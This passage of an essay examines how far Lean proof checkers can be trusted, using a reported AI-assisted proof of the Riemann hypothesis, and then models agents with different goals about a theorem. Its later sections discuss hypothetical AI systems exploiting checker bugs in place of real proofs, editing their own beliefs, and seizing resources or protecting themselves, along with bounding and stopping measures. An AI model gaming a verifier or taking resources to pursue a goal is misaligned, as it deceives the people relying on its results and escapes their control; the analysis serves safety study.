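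Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who wanted to accept nothing that he could still doubt. It is too strict for everyday life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can adopt it because their objects are abstract. For example, if you doubt that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice, you can try to picture a third crossing, and failing will help convince you. He also cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but Friedman finds a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human sceptic. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) similarly hold, in *The Industrialization of Noise*, that a theorem deserves belief only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their work.

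The best reply is in sunshowers's *When science communicators spread misinformation* (2026), which concerns the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone can download the file and run the check. If Lean's logic is sound and the program implements it correctly, whatever it accepts is true, whether or not anyone understands the proof. The person running the check doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the file, and the check involves no random choices that an author could rig. She does have to trust the checker, but the Lean community has built several separate ones, and a false proof would have to pass them all. Duede and Davey's defence of Burge supports this reply by arguing that an opaque AI system can't give us a priori knowledge directly, but can with the help of a checker that automates human ways of checking proofs.

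Friedman is right that people who have only read that a proof passed Lean are relying on testimony. He is also right that a certificate doesn't provide understanding, and sunshowers agrees that one may reasonably refuse to call a certificate a full proof for that reason. But Friedman's standard for knowledge is too demanding. The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, has a proof of around 10,000 pages that Easwaran says no single person has been able to follow in full. By Friedman's standard, nobody knows that theorem, and anyone who did work through the whole proof would be relying on memory for most of it.

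The reply works only if the file proves the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it.

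## How much does each goal depend on proof checkers?

How a proof checker helps an agent depends on the agent's goal. If the agent wants an accurate credence in φ, the checker's verdict is evidence, and it is more useful the more reliable the checker is. An agent that wants φ to be true can also treat the verdict as evidence, but that evidence is useful only if φ also matters to another of its goals, as it did for the paperclip maker. An agent that wants to believe φ uses the verdict to raise its confidence, so it needs a convincing checker, not necessarily a reliable one. If it needs a credence of 0.95, it might even prefer a checker that accepts a few bad proofs, just as it preferred a slightly unreliable test of φ.

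An agent that wants a proof uses a checker to find out whether it has succeeded. Checking a proof doesn't change whether it is valid, so the agent can meet its goal without a checker. But it may then stop at an invalid proof, as Kempe did, or keep looking after it has found a valid one.

"This string is a valid proof" and "this machine printed OK" are different claims. The first is a mathematical claim about a string and some rules, true or false in the same way as 17 × 3 = 51. The second is about what a particular computer did on a particular day. The machine might print OK for a string that isn't a proof because of a bug, a faulty memory chip, or someone replacing the program with one that always prints OK. It might also run out of memory halfway through checking a valid proof and print nothing. An agent with a proof goal wants the first claim to be true and usually has to infer it from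 the second.

### What the kernel does

People and AI systems rarely write a Lean proof in full. They write something more like an outline, and a large program fills in the missing steps. That program then passes the completed proof to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. A bug in the large program may prevent a valid proof from being accepted, but it can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid one.

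The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built a system called Automath on similar lines in the late 1960s. Logicians now say a system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proofs that a small, independent program can check. Anyone who distrusts the system's own kernel can write another.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack asked what you should do if somebody hands you a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is far too long to read. Pollack separated the question of whether the string is a derivation in the stated system from the question of whether its last line means what you mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. A simple checker can settle the first, but you have to read the statement and its definitions yourself to settle the second. So you read a short checking program and a short statement instead of a long proof. Pollack conceded that this still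 differs from reading a proof in a journal, because you also have to believe that a physical machine ran the program correctly.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the proof is 13 million lines long and was generated in 11 days. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales's own subject, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took people about 20 years of work and came to about 500,000 lines.

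Some systems don't store proofs. In a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, only the rules of inference can create an object that the system labels "theorem", so the system can discard each proof step after performing it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, prefers this design and compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down. Milner's design may be just as good as one that stores proofs for an agent that only wants to know whether φ is true. But an agent that wants a token of a formal proof needs the stored proof, or a script that can regenerate it.

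### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned Pollack's two problems into four practical questions. He posted them on the Xena blog on 12 November 2026, about a month after OpenAI released its 722 papers. Some people assumed that the papers with Lean files must be correct, while others thought that Lean's recent bugs had made its verdict worthless. Buzzard rejects both views. He thinks a Lean file can be strong evidence, particularly once someone has asked:

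1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard shows how the first can go wrong with a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition, because a false statement can be well formed, but it would reject any attempt to prove it.

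A misstatement that makes a theorem *easier* is more dangerous, because a proof of it can go through. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) points out that a file can compile even if it assumes something impossible, from which anything follows, or proves less than its author intended. The researchers told one AI model to translate each Lean statement back into literal English without repairing any mistakes, and had another compare the translation with the original.

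Checking a statement can be a lot of work. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and he thought the strongest evidence for the definitions was that the proof worked. The proof is some evidence, because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and shouldn't have a proof. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof wouldn't reveal the error.

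Buzzard found that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Hearing that the paper "comes with Lean code" might reassure someone who wanted to believe Lech's conjecture, but the code wouldn't give someone who wanted a formal proof of the conjecture what they were looking for.

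Even when a formal proof establishes the right theorem, it may differ from the proof in the paper. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that the result is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. An agent that cares only about whether φ is true can ignore the mismatch, but one that wants to understand the formal proof can't rely on the paper to explain it.

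When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile them. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

The third question is separate because a large file might redefine a term or add an axiom without the reader noticing. A file that takes φ as an axiom can prove φ in one line, much as the system T proved that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The tool Comparator guards against this. According to Lean's documentation, the user supplies one file with the intended statement and a blank in place of the proof, another file with the purported proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the second file proves exactly what the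 first one states.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

Buzzard's last question had become urgent on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

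The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that each checker had its own bug and that the file got past both. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. The Lean team pushed a fix for the kernel one hour after the report. De Moura stresses that the bug was in the program, not in Lean's logic.

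When two machines printed OK for a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an agent that wanted a disproof would still not have had one. An agent that wanted to *believe* the conjecture false would have had what it wanted for about three days, and could have kept that belief longer by avoiding the news that the disproof was invalid.

Paulson took the episode as evidence against independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and this time the independent checker had failed too. The postmortem, published two days after his post, partly answers him. An OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several, and nanoda caught every one. This shows that the two programs often fail in different places, though it isn't quite the case Paulson asked for, because nobody had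 used those mistakes to pass off a false theorem.

Another remedy is to prove that a checker works. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an early design for a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner's later checker, con-leche, instead comes with a single proof that covers every file it could accept.

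*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the proof checker con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that some sets behave as the accepted definitions and theorems require. If the set theory is consistent, con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of a contradiction. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, but not in the compiler that turns it into machine code or in the software it runs on. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, because Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's. He also used a tool to prove that the translation follows the same method.

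AI systems made this work urgent because they had become very good at finding bugs. People also worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he hadn't yet seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. A year earlier, Rute (2025) had said in a Lean discussion forum that AI proofs that merely look believable were rare so far, even counting much simpler tricks, such as placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Neither remark is a systematic survey. The worry also depends on the agent's goal. An agent that gets its utility from the checker's approval, like the one with the delusion box, would value a kernel bug as much as a proof, and the bug would often be easier to produce.

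### Why more checkers stop helping

Suppose someone submits an invalid proof, and each checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting it. If the checkers err independently, the chance that three of them all accept it is 0.001³, or one in a billion. But they might also share a fault. The July bug, for example, affected another checker, lean4lean, whose developer had carried that part over from the official kernel. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared fault that makes all three accept the proof, the overall chance that they all accept it is about 1 in 10,000, because the chance of three independent errors adds almost nothing.

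| Checkers | Independent errors only | With a shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,901 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |

With three checkers, the shared fault is about 100,000 times as likely to cause a mistake as three independent errors are, so a fourth checker reduces the risk by almost nothing. Using checkers with different authors, languages and methods, or proving one of them correct, helps far more because it makes the shared fault less likely.

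Your remaining doubt should also depend on how plausible the proof was beforehand. If you thought it had an even chance of being valid, three acceptances leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that it's invalid. If you gave it a 1 in 100 chance of being valid, which is generous for an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they leave about a 1% chance that it's invalid.

These numbers apply only if nobody designed the file to fool the checkers. An author who tries thousands of bad files until one passes is like the one who picked numbers that let 91 pass the prime test. The checker's low error rate on typical files then matters little, because the author needs only one bad file to pass. A verified checker helps because its proof covers every file, including those an adversary would choose.

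Any proof about a checker must itself be checked. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a fault in the official kernel might have caused it to accept a faulty proof. Proofs about more kernels would make that less likely, but three assumptions would remain. The computers must have worked properly, which people can test by repeating the check on different machines. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by φ, which someone has to judge by reading it. The underlying set theory must be consistent, which it can't prove about itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

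*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean's logic with a set theory slightly stronger than the standard one. The stronger theory adds the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. The paper shows that Lean's logic and this stronger theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. For these statements, trusting Lean's logic therefore amounts to trusting the stronger set theory.

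A consistent system can still prove a false statement, as T showed, but a consistent set theory could not prove the Riemann hypothesis if it were false, for the same reason as with Goldbach's conjecture. The hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be, and a long enough calculation would expose any exception. For this theorem, then, the last assumption is only that the set theory is consistent.

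### Seventeen million lines

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the primes are distributed. The function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have real part 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

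On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version, drafted with Claude, had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He wrote that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

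Alpöge's proof was valid, but hardly anyone could read it, and the note didn't persuade anybody by itself. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it read as if an insane person had written it, and added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Torres records a contrasting case from the same day, when Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, written without AI. The draft was readable, but about eight hours later Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

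The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day, with an answer to each of Buzzard's questions.

Alpöge's final theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes 1. This definition is far easier to check than 5,600 lines about simple groups.

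Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors on the day of the release. The files depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

To check that Alpöge's code proves the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file with only the statement, based on Mathlib alone. Comparator and a similar tool built into con-leche confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.

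Lean's official kernel accepted every file, and several independent checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof. The exported copy could not run code, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect these checkers. Sutherland's run of nanoda took just under 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three.

Sutherland's log also shows why a missing OK isn't a refutation. Older versions of con-leche and its Rust translation gave no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one of its features, but the newer con-leche accepted it. Another checker couldn't finish five files until Sutherland raised its step limit.

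The two communities declared "full confidence" in the proof before all the planned checks had finished. On the morning of 22 November, as Maier notes, the official kernel had accepted the files one by one but was still checking the complete exported proof. Waiting a few more days would have done little harm, but several independent checkers had already accepted the whole proof, so another successful check could hardly have changed anyone's confidence in it.

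A shorter proof soon made the point moot. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the new version's theorems are identical to the original ones, and that all six kernels in the test accepted it on 26 November after a five-hour run. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs failed. They could still all fail for one shared reason, but that is less likely with the rewritten version, because a file that exploited some obscure fault would probably stop doing so after losing more than 99% of its lines.

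### Who got what they wanted?

Anyone who wanted the Riemann hypothesis to be true, perhaps including Riemann in 1859, had what they wanted all along.

A mathematician with a credence of 0.9 who accepted the certificate gained about 0.1 if she wanted to believe the hypothesis. If she wanted an accurate credence, she gained only about 0.01, because her squared error was already small. She didn't need to run a checker herself, as long as she had good reason to trust those who did. Someone already certain of the hypothesis gained nothing under either goal.

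Alpöge's proof goal was satisfied before his announcement, when he first had a complete and valid file. The checks on 20 and 21 November only let other people know that it was a proof. That took about a day, whereas Heegner's proof wasn't recognized until after his death. Everyone else could get a token by downloading 7.7 gigabytes, but checking it took about 100 gigabytes of memory, which few people have at home. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the shorter version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer that already has Mathlib. So access to a proof spread widely within a week.

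These agents have a proof in Lean's logic. Someone who wanted a proof in Peano arithmetic still doesn't have one and may never get one, because Alpöge's result leaves open whether Peano arithmetic can prove the hypothesis.

Understanding was further off. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. The outline is clearer than the details. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes three stages:

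1. Tools from many parts of number theory give an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, which holds throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the line with real part 1/2 would leave a trace in those sums that the limit rules out. So there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero to the left of the line, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, with one to the right. So there are none on the left either.

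Specialists understand the second and third stages well. The first is the difficult one, and Alpöge credits Claude with its decisive idea. The proof builds on the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method for an analogous problem, in which a polynomial equals zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one highly symmetric kind of function to another.

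Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves what is needed, so the gap isn't a reason to doubt the theorem, but much work remains for someone who wants to follow the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

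Avigad and colleagues had argued in October that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it, and that its value comes mostly from what people can do with it beyond establishing correctness. They were thinking of theorems such as Fermat's, which nobody seriously doubted, but until November nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. A proof that only certified the result was very valuable to an agent that wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, even if it gave little to one that wanted new methods.

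The Clay Mathematics Institute commented on the proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification alone doesn't meet its rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. An agent that wanted the million dollars would therefore still need a readable account of the proof. Even if a suitable journal published one at once, the institute's two-year wait after publication would delay the prize until at least December 2028.

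## How would agents with these goals act in the same situation?

Suppose that four agents each have a credence of 0.7 in φ. One wants φ to be true, one wants to believe φ, one wants a proof of φ, and one wants an accurate credence in φ. Each may choose one of four options, and for now none of them costs anything:

- Do nothing.
- Search for a proof. The search finds one half the time if φ is true, and never if φ is false.
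- Ask an expert. She says "proved" half the time if φ is true, and 2% of the time if φ is false.
- Edit its own credence to 1.

The search succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the agent's credence in φ then rises to 1. It fails with probability 0.65. Since 0.35 of that comes from cases where φ is true but the search missed the proof, a failure lowers the agent's credence to 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54.

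The expert says "proved" with probability 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.356. If she does, the agent's credence in the theorem rises to 0.35 / 0.356, or about 0.98. If she says anything else, the agent's credence falls to 0.35 / 0.644, or about 0.54.

The table gives the expected utility of each option, with accuracy measured by squared error as before.

| Goal | Do nothing | Search | Ask | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
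| Truth | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Belief | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Proof | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The truth goal gives every option the same score because none of them changes whether φ is true.

For an agent that wants to believe the theorem, searching and asking leave its confidence unchanged on average, as honest inquiry always does for a coherent agent, so only editing its own beliefs raises its expected confidence.

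An agent with a proof goal should search, because no other option on the list can produce a proof. The expert gives only her word. If she also sent a copy of the proof whenever she truthfully said "proved", asking her would score 0.35 too.

An agent with the accuracy goal ranks editing last, because it thinks there is a 30% chance that editing would leave it certain of a falsehood. It ranks searching slightly above asking, because a proof would leave no doubt, while the expert's answer of "proved" would leave about 2%.

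### Adding costs and changing the expert

Each utility function runs from 0 to 1, so one can ask how much utility an agent would give up for its favourite option. An agent with a truth goal would give up none, and it would choose whichever option takes the fewest resources, however small the difference.

An agent with a belief goal would pay up to 0.30 to edit its credence. If editing costs more than that, it does nothing, and it never pays for a search or an expert. The expert's reliability doesn't matter to it as long as it knows how reliable she is, because its average credence after hearing her answer is 0.70 whether she is infallible or answers by tossing a coin.

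If the belief goal has a threshold of 0.95, doing nothing scores 0, searching 0.35, asking 0.356 and editing 1. As with the slightly unreliable test earlier, the agent prefers asking someone who is sometimes wrong to searching, as long as her false-alarm rate stays below about 6%.

An agent with a proof goal would search at a cost of up to 0.35. If it can ask the expert before deciding whether to search, her answer can make a search worthwhile, as the colleague's did in the section on testimony. The table doesn't include this option, so the expert looks useless to the agent there. Once she has said "proved", a search that costs 0.4 has a net value of about 0.09. She says so with a probability of 0.356, so asking is worth about 0.03. This assumes that her answer gives no information about how easy the proof is to find. She is worth consulting when a search costs between about 0.27 and 0.49.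 Outside that range her answer makes no difference, because the agent will search anyway if the cost is lower and won't search at all if it is higher.

The agent with the accuracy goal prefers searching to asking, but this is the most fragile result in the table. The scores differ by only 0.004, so the agent would ask the expert if the search cost were even 0.01 higher, or if she recognised 53% of true conjectures instead of 50%. The score for asking would rise to 0.93 with the colleague from the section on testimony, who was better at recognising true conjectures, and fall to 0.82 with an expert whose false-alarm rate was 10%.

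Public announcements can be much less reliable than that. Maier notes that people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. But even an agent with a hopeless expert would rather do nothing than edit its credence, because editing lowers its expected accuracy by 0.09 however good or bad the expert is.

### One more search

So far, these agents could search only once, but they might be able to search again. After one failed search, an agent with a proof goal still has a credence of 0.54 in φ, so a second search as good as the first would have a 27% chance of success. Three more failures would lower its credence to 0.37, then 0.23, then 0.13. If each search reduces its utility by 0.1, the agent gives up after four failures, because a fifth search would have only a 6% chance of success. If each search reduces its utility by 0.001, the agent gives up after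 eleven failures.

If searching has no downside for the agent, it never gives up. Even if each search needed ten times as much computing power as the one before, the agent would start a thirtieth search after 29 failures, with about a two in a billion chance of success.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes an agent like this in a well-known thought experiment called the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe. An AI has the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, meaning that it wants this for its own sake. It turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, including the bodies of the people who once cared about the answer. Building this hardware kills everyone, although the answer itself is harmless and is what the designers asked for.

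Bostrom credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. His source is a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who report only that Minsky once suggested it. In their version, the AI takes over the Earth's resources. The solar-system version and the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" appear earlier, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in a passage that doesn't mention Minsky.

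In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation in about 1990 with Minsky, who was then chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. Drexler wrote this about 25 years later, but the remark fits Minsky's other views. An essay from the University of Houston describes his warnings in the early 1980s about programs that make themselves more powerful and about how badly people express what they want.

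The idea is probably Minsky's, though his first version may have been about chess. Logic already settles whether White can force a win, just as it settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and in both versions the machine wants computers to find out the answer.

### Never certain of having finished

Bostrom argues that the AI might not stop once it has a proof. His example is an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making a million, it can't be completely certain that it has, because its senses and memories could be wrong. Making more paperclips slightly raises the probability that it has made enough, so it carries on.

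Asking for *exactly* a million paperclips doesn't solve the problem. The AI would stop making them, but it could count them again, inspect each one repeatedly, and build more computers to work out how it might have gone wrong. Asking for any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 fails for the same reason.

The agent can be wrong even about whether it has a proof, because it has to rely on a machine to check whether a string is a valid proof, and the machine could have made an error.

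Suppose that several checkers have accepted the agent's proof, and that it puts the remaining chance of an error at 1 in 10,000. One more check would have a 50% chance of noticing an error if there were one, and the agent would then have a 50% chance of finding a valid proof. The check adds

0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.000025

to its expected utility. That is very little, but if checking is free, it is better than stopping. If the remaining doubt is mostly about a fault that all the checkers share, the agent has a reason to build a different kind of computer.

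Yudkowsky considers "once-off" goals, whose achievement no later event can undo. "Find a proof at some time" would be one. He argues that an agent that has achieved such a goal places no value on its own continued existence. All its options would then be equally good to it, as they are for an agent with a truth goal. He thinks it would most likely become inactive, fixate on some leftover subgoal, or act at random.

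But the options are exactly tied only if the agent is certain that it has succeeded, and Bostrom argues that a sensible agent never would be. The goal of *holding* a proof is ongoing regardless, because somebody could delete the file, so an agent with that goal also has a reason to make backups and guard them.

### Which goals lead to the catastrophe?

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom claim that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want to take the resources that people depend on. Their example is the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the example works depends on what "solving" means.

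If an agent's goal is to have a proof of the theorem, more computing power improves its chances of finding one. Once it has a proof, the extra computing power helps it recheck the proof.

Bostrom's word "evaluating" suggests something closer to an accuracy goal. Such a goal would also give the agent a reason to acquire computers, since settling φ would raise its expected score from 0.79 to 1. But the agent would have more ways to succeed, because a refutation or the word of a sufficiently reliable expert would do as well as a proof. It may therefore have less reason to build anything.

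Muehlhauser and Bostrom's claim includes the word "almost", which allows for exceptions such as a pure truth goal. An agent with this goal has no use for computers, because filling the solar system with them would not make the Riemann hypothesis more likely to be true. But the agent also has no reason to avoid destroying the solar system, because every action scores 0.70.

An agent that wants to believe φ might also take over the solar system, but to defend its belief rather than to do mathematics. Editing a credence probably takes very little computing power, and an agent that cares only about its credence at one moment would then be finished. But an agent that wants to *go on* believing φ has a reason to protect its edited state. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that has seized control of its own reward signal. Like a drug addict securing a supply, the AI would still have a reason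 to act on the world, because it could always use another backup system or more computers to look for threats it hasn't thought of. Bostrom grants that some designs might just become inactive and harmless.

The agent that starts a thirtieth search has no desire to dominate anyone. It seeks more computing power because that makes a proof slightly more likely, and nothing but a proof counts in its utility function. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book. He asks why a very intelligent robot would want to take over the world, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it, and a highly intelligent agent with a truth goal would have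 no reason to take over anything. The agent that wants a proof does have a reason to acquire more computing power, even without the psychology he describes.

A commenter on the guide objects, more practically, that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stops optimising. This is a good reason to expect ordinary machines to stop, but Bostrom's argument is about an AI so powerful that it no longer depends on anyone to pay for its electricity.

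The proof of November 2026 makes the Riemann hypothesis a poor example, because an agent that wants a proof can now download one. This doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which assumes only that more computers would make success a little more likely, not that a proof would require a solar system's worth of them. That is still true for open conjectures. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, an agent that wants only a proof has a reason to recheck the one it downloads, because it will still have some tiny doubt about it and, unlike people who are confident of a proof, has nothing else to do.

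### Safer ways to ask for a proof

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses the example of Mickey Mouse enchanting a broom to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The proof goal has the same form. Both tasks are modest, but neither goal limits the resources the agent may use or specifies when it should stop.

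The agent could be allowed to settle for a plan that is good enough. Bostrom imagines an AI that stops looking for plans as soon as it finds one with a 95% chance of success. He objects that the first such plan it finds might use every available resource. A proof goal can also make this threshold unreachable. If the agent's credence in φ is 0.7, no plan can have more than a 70% chance of producing a valid proof. Asking for a proof *or* a refutation raises that limit, though some statements may have neither in the chosen system.

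Penalizing the agent for the resources it uses seems more promising, since a penalty of 0.1 per search was enough to make it give up after four failures. However, it's difficult to penalize the use of every resource. If the designer penalizes electricity use but not land use, the agent has no reason to limit how much land it uses. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests capping the energy used by everything under the AI's control. But it's hard to define control in a way that covers, for example, people whom the AI has persuaded to build computers for it.

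In a bounded search, the system runs on an assigned computer for a fixed number of steps and then returns whatever it has found. A deadline alone wouldn't limit its resources, because an agent with a year to find a proof has a reason to gather as many computers as it can within the year. Counting only proofs that come from the assigned computer wouldn't be enough either. The agent could find a proof elsewhere and copy it over, so the limit has to apply to everything the system does.

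Drexler proposes building AI systems like this, which would compute with assigned resources and complete each task by delivering an answer. He also suggests restricting what they know. A theorem prover could receive and output only mathematical expressions, and its operators could restart it from a saved copy so that it didn't carry information from one problem to the next. Such a system would be less able to form plans about the outside world. Drexler acknowledges that people could still combine safe components into a risky system.

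A bounded search may also find nothing. In the example above, a failed search lowered the agent's credence only from 0.7 to 0.54, so the person who asked has learned little and must decide whether a longer search is worth running.

A stopping rule, such as halting at the first string that a given proof checker accepts, prevents the rechecking. The designer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of error and can do any further checking separately. This works if halting is part of how the program runs, but not if the agent gets its utility from the checker's acceptance, since exploiting a bug in the checker would then earn the same utility as finding a proof. The rule also doesn't restrain the agent before it finds a proof, and it never takes effect if φ has no proof in the system, so the search must be bounded as well.

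Yudkowsky thinks the basic mistake is making the proof a final goal. People who ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis want it for some further purpose. They want someone to be around to hear the answer, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If the AI wants the proof only as a way of giving people what they ask for, destroying them would defeat its purpose. Yudkowsky expects an AI clever enough to convert the solar system to notice this.

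The AI would then need a correct description of what people want, however, and that is much harder to write than φ. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* disagrees, and proposes the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. If an AI can't understand the second part, the commenter argues, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either. That may be true of paperclips, but it isn't true of proofs, because mathematicians have an exact definition of a valid proof, which a small program can apply, and no such definition of leaving the world undisturbed.
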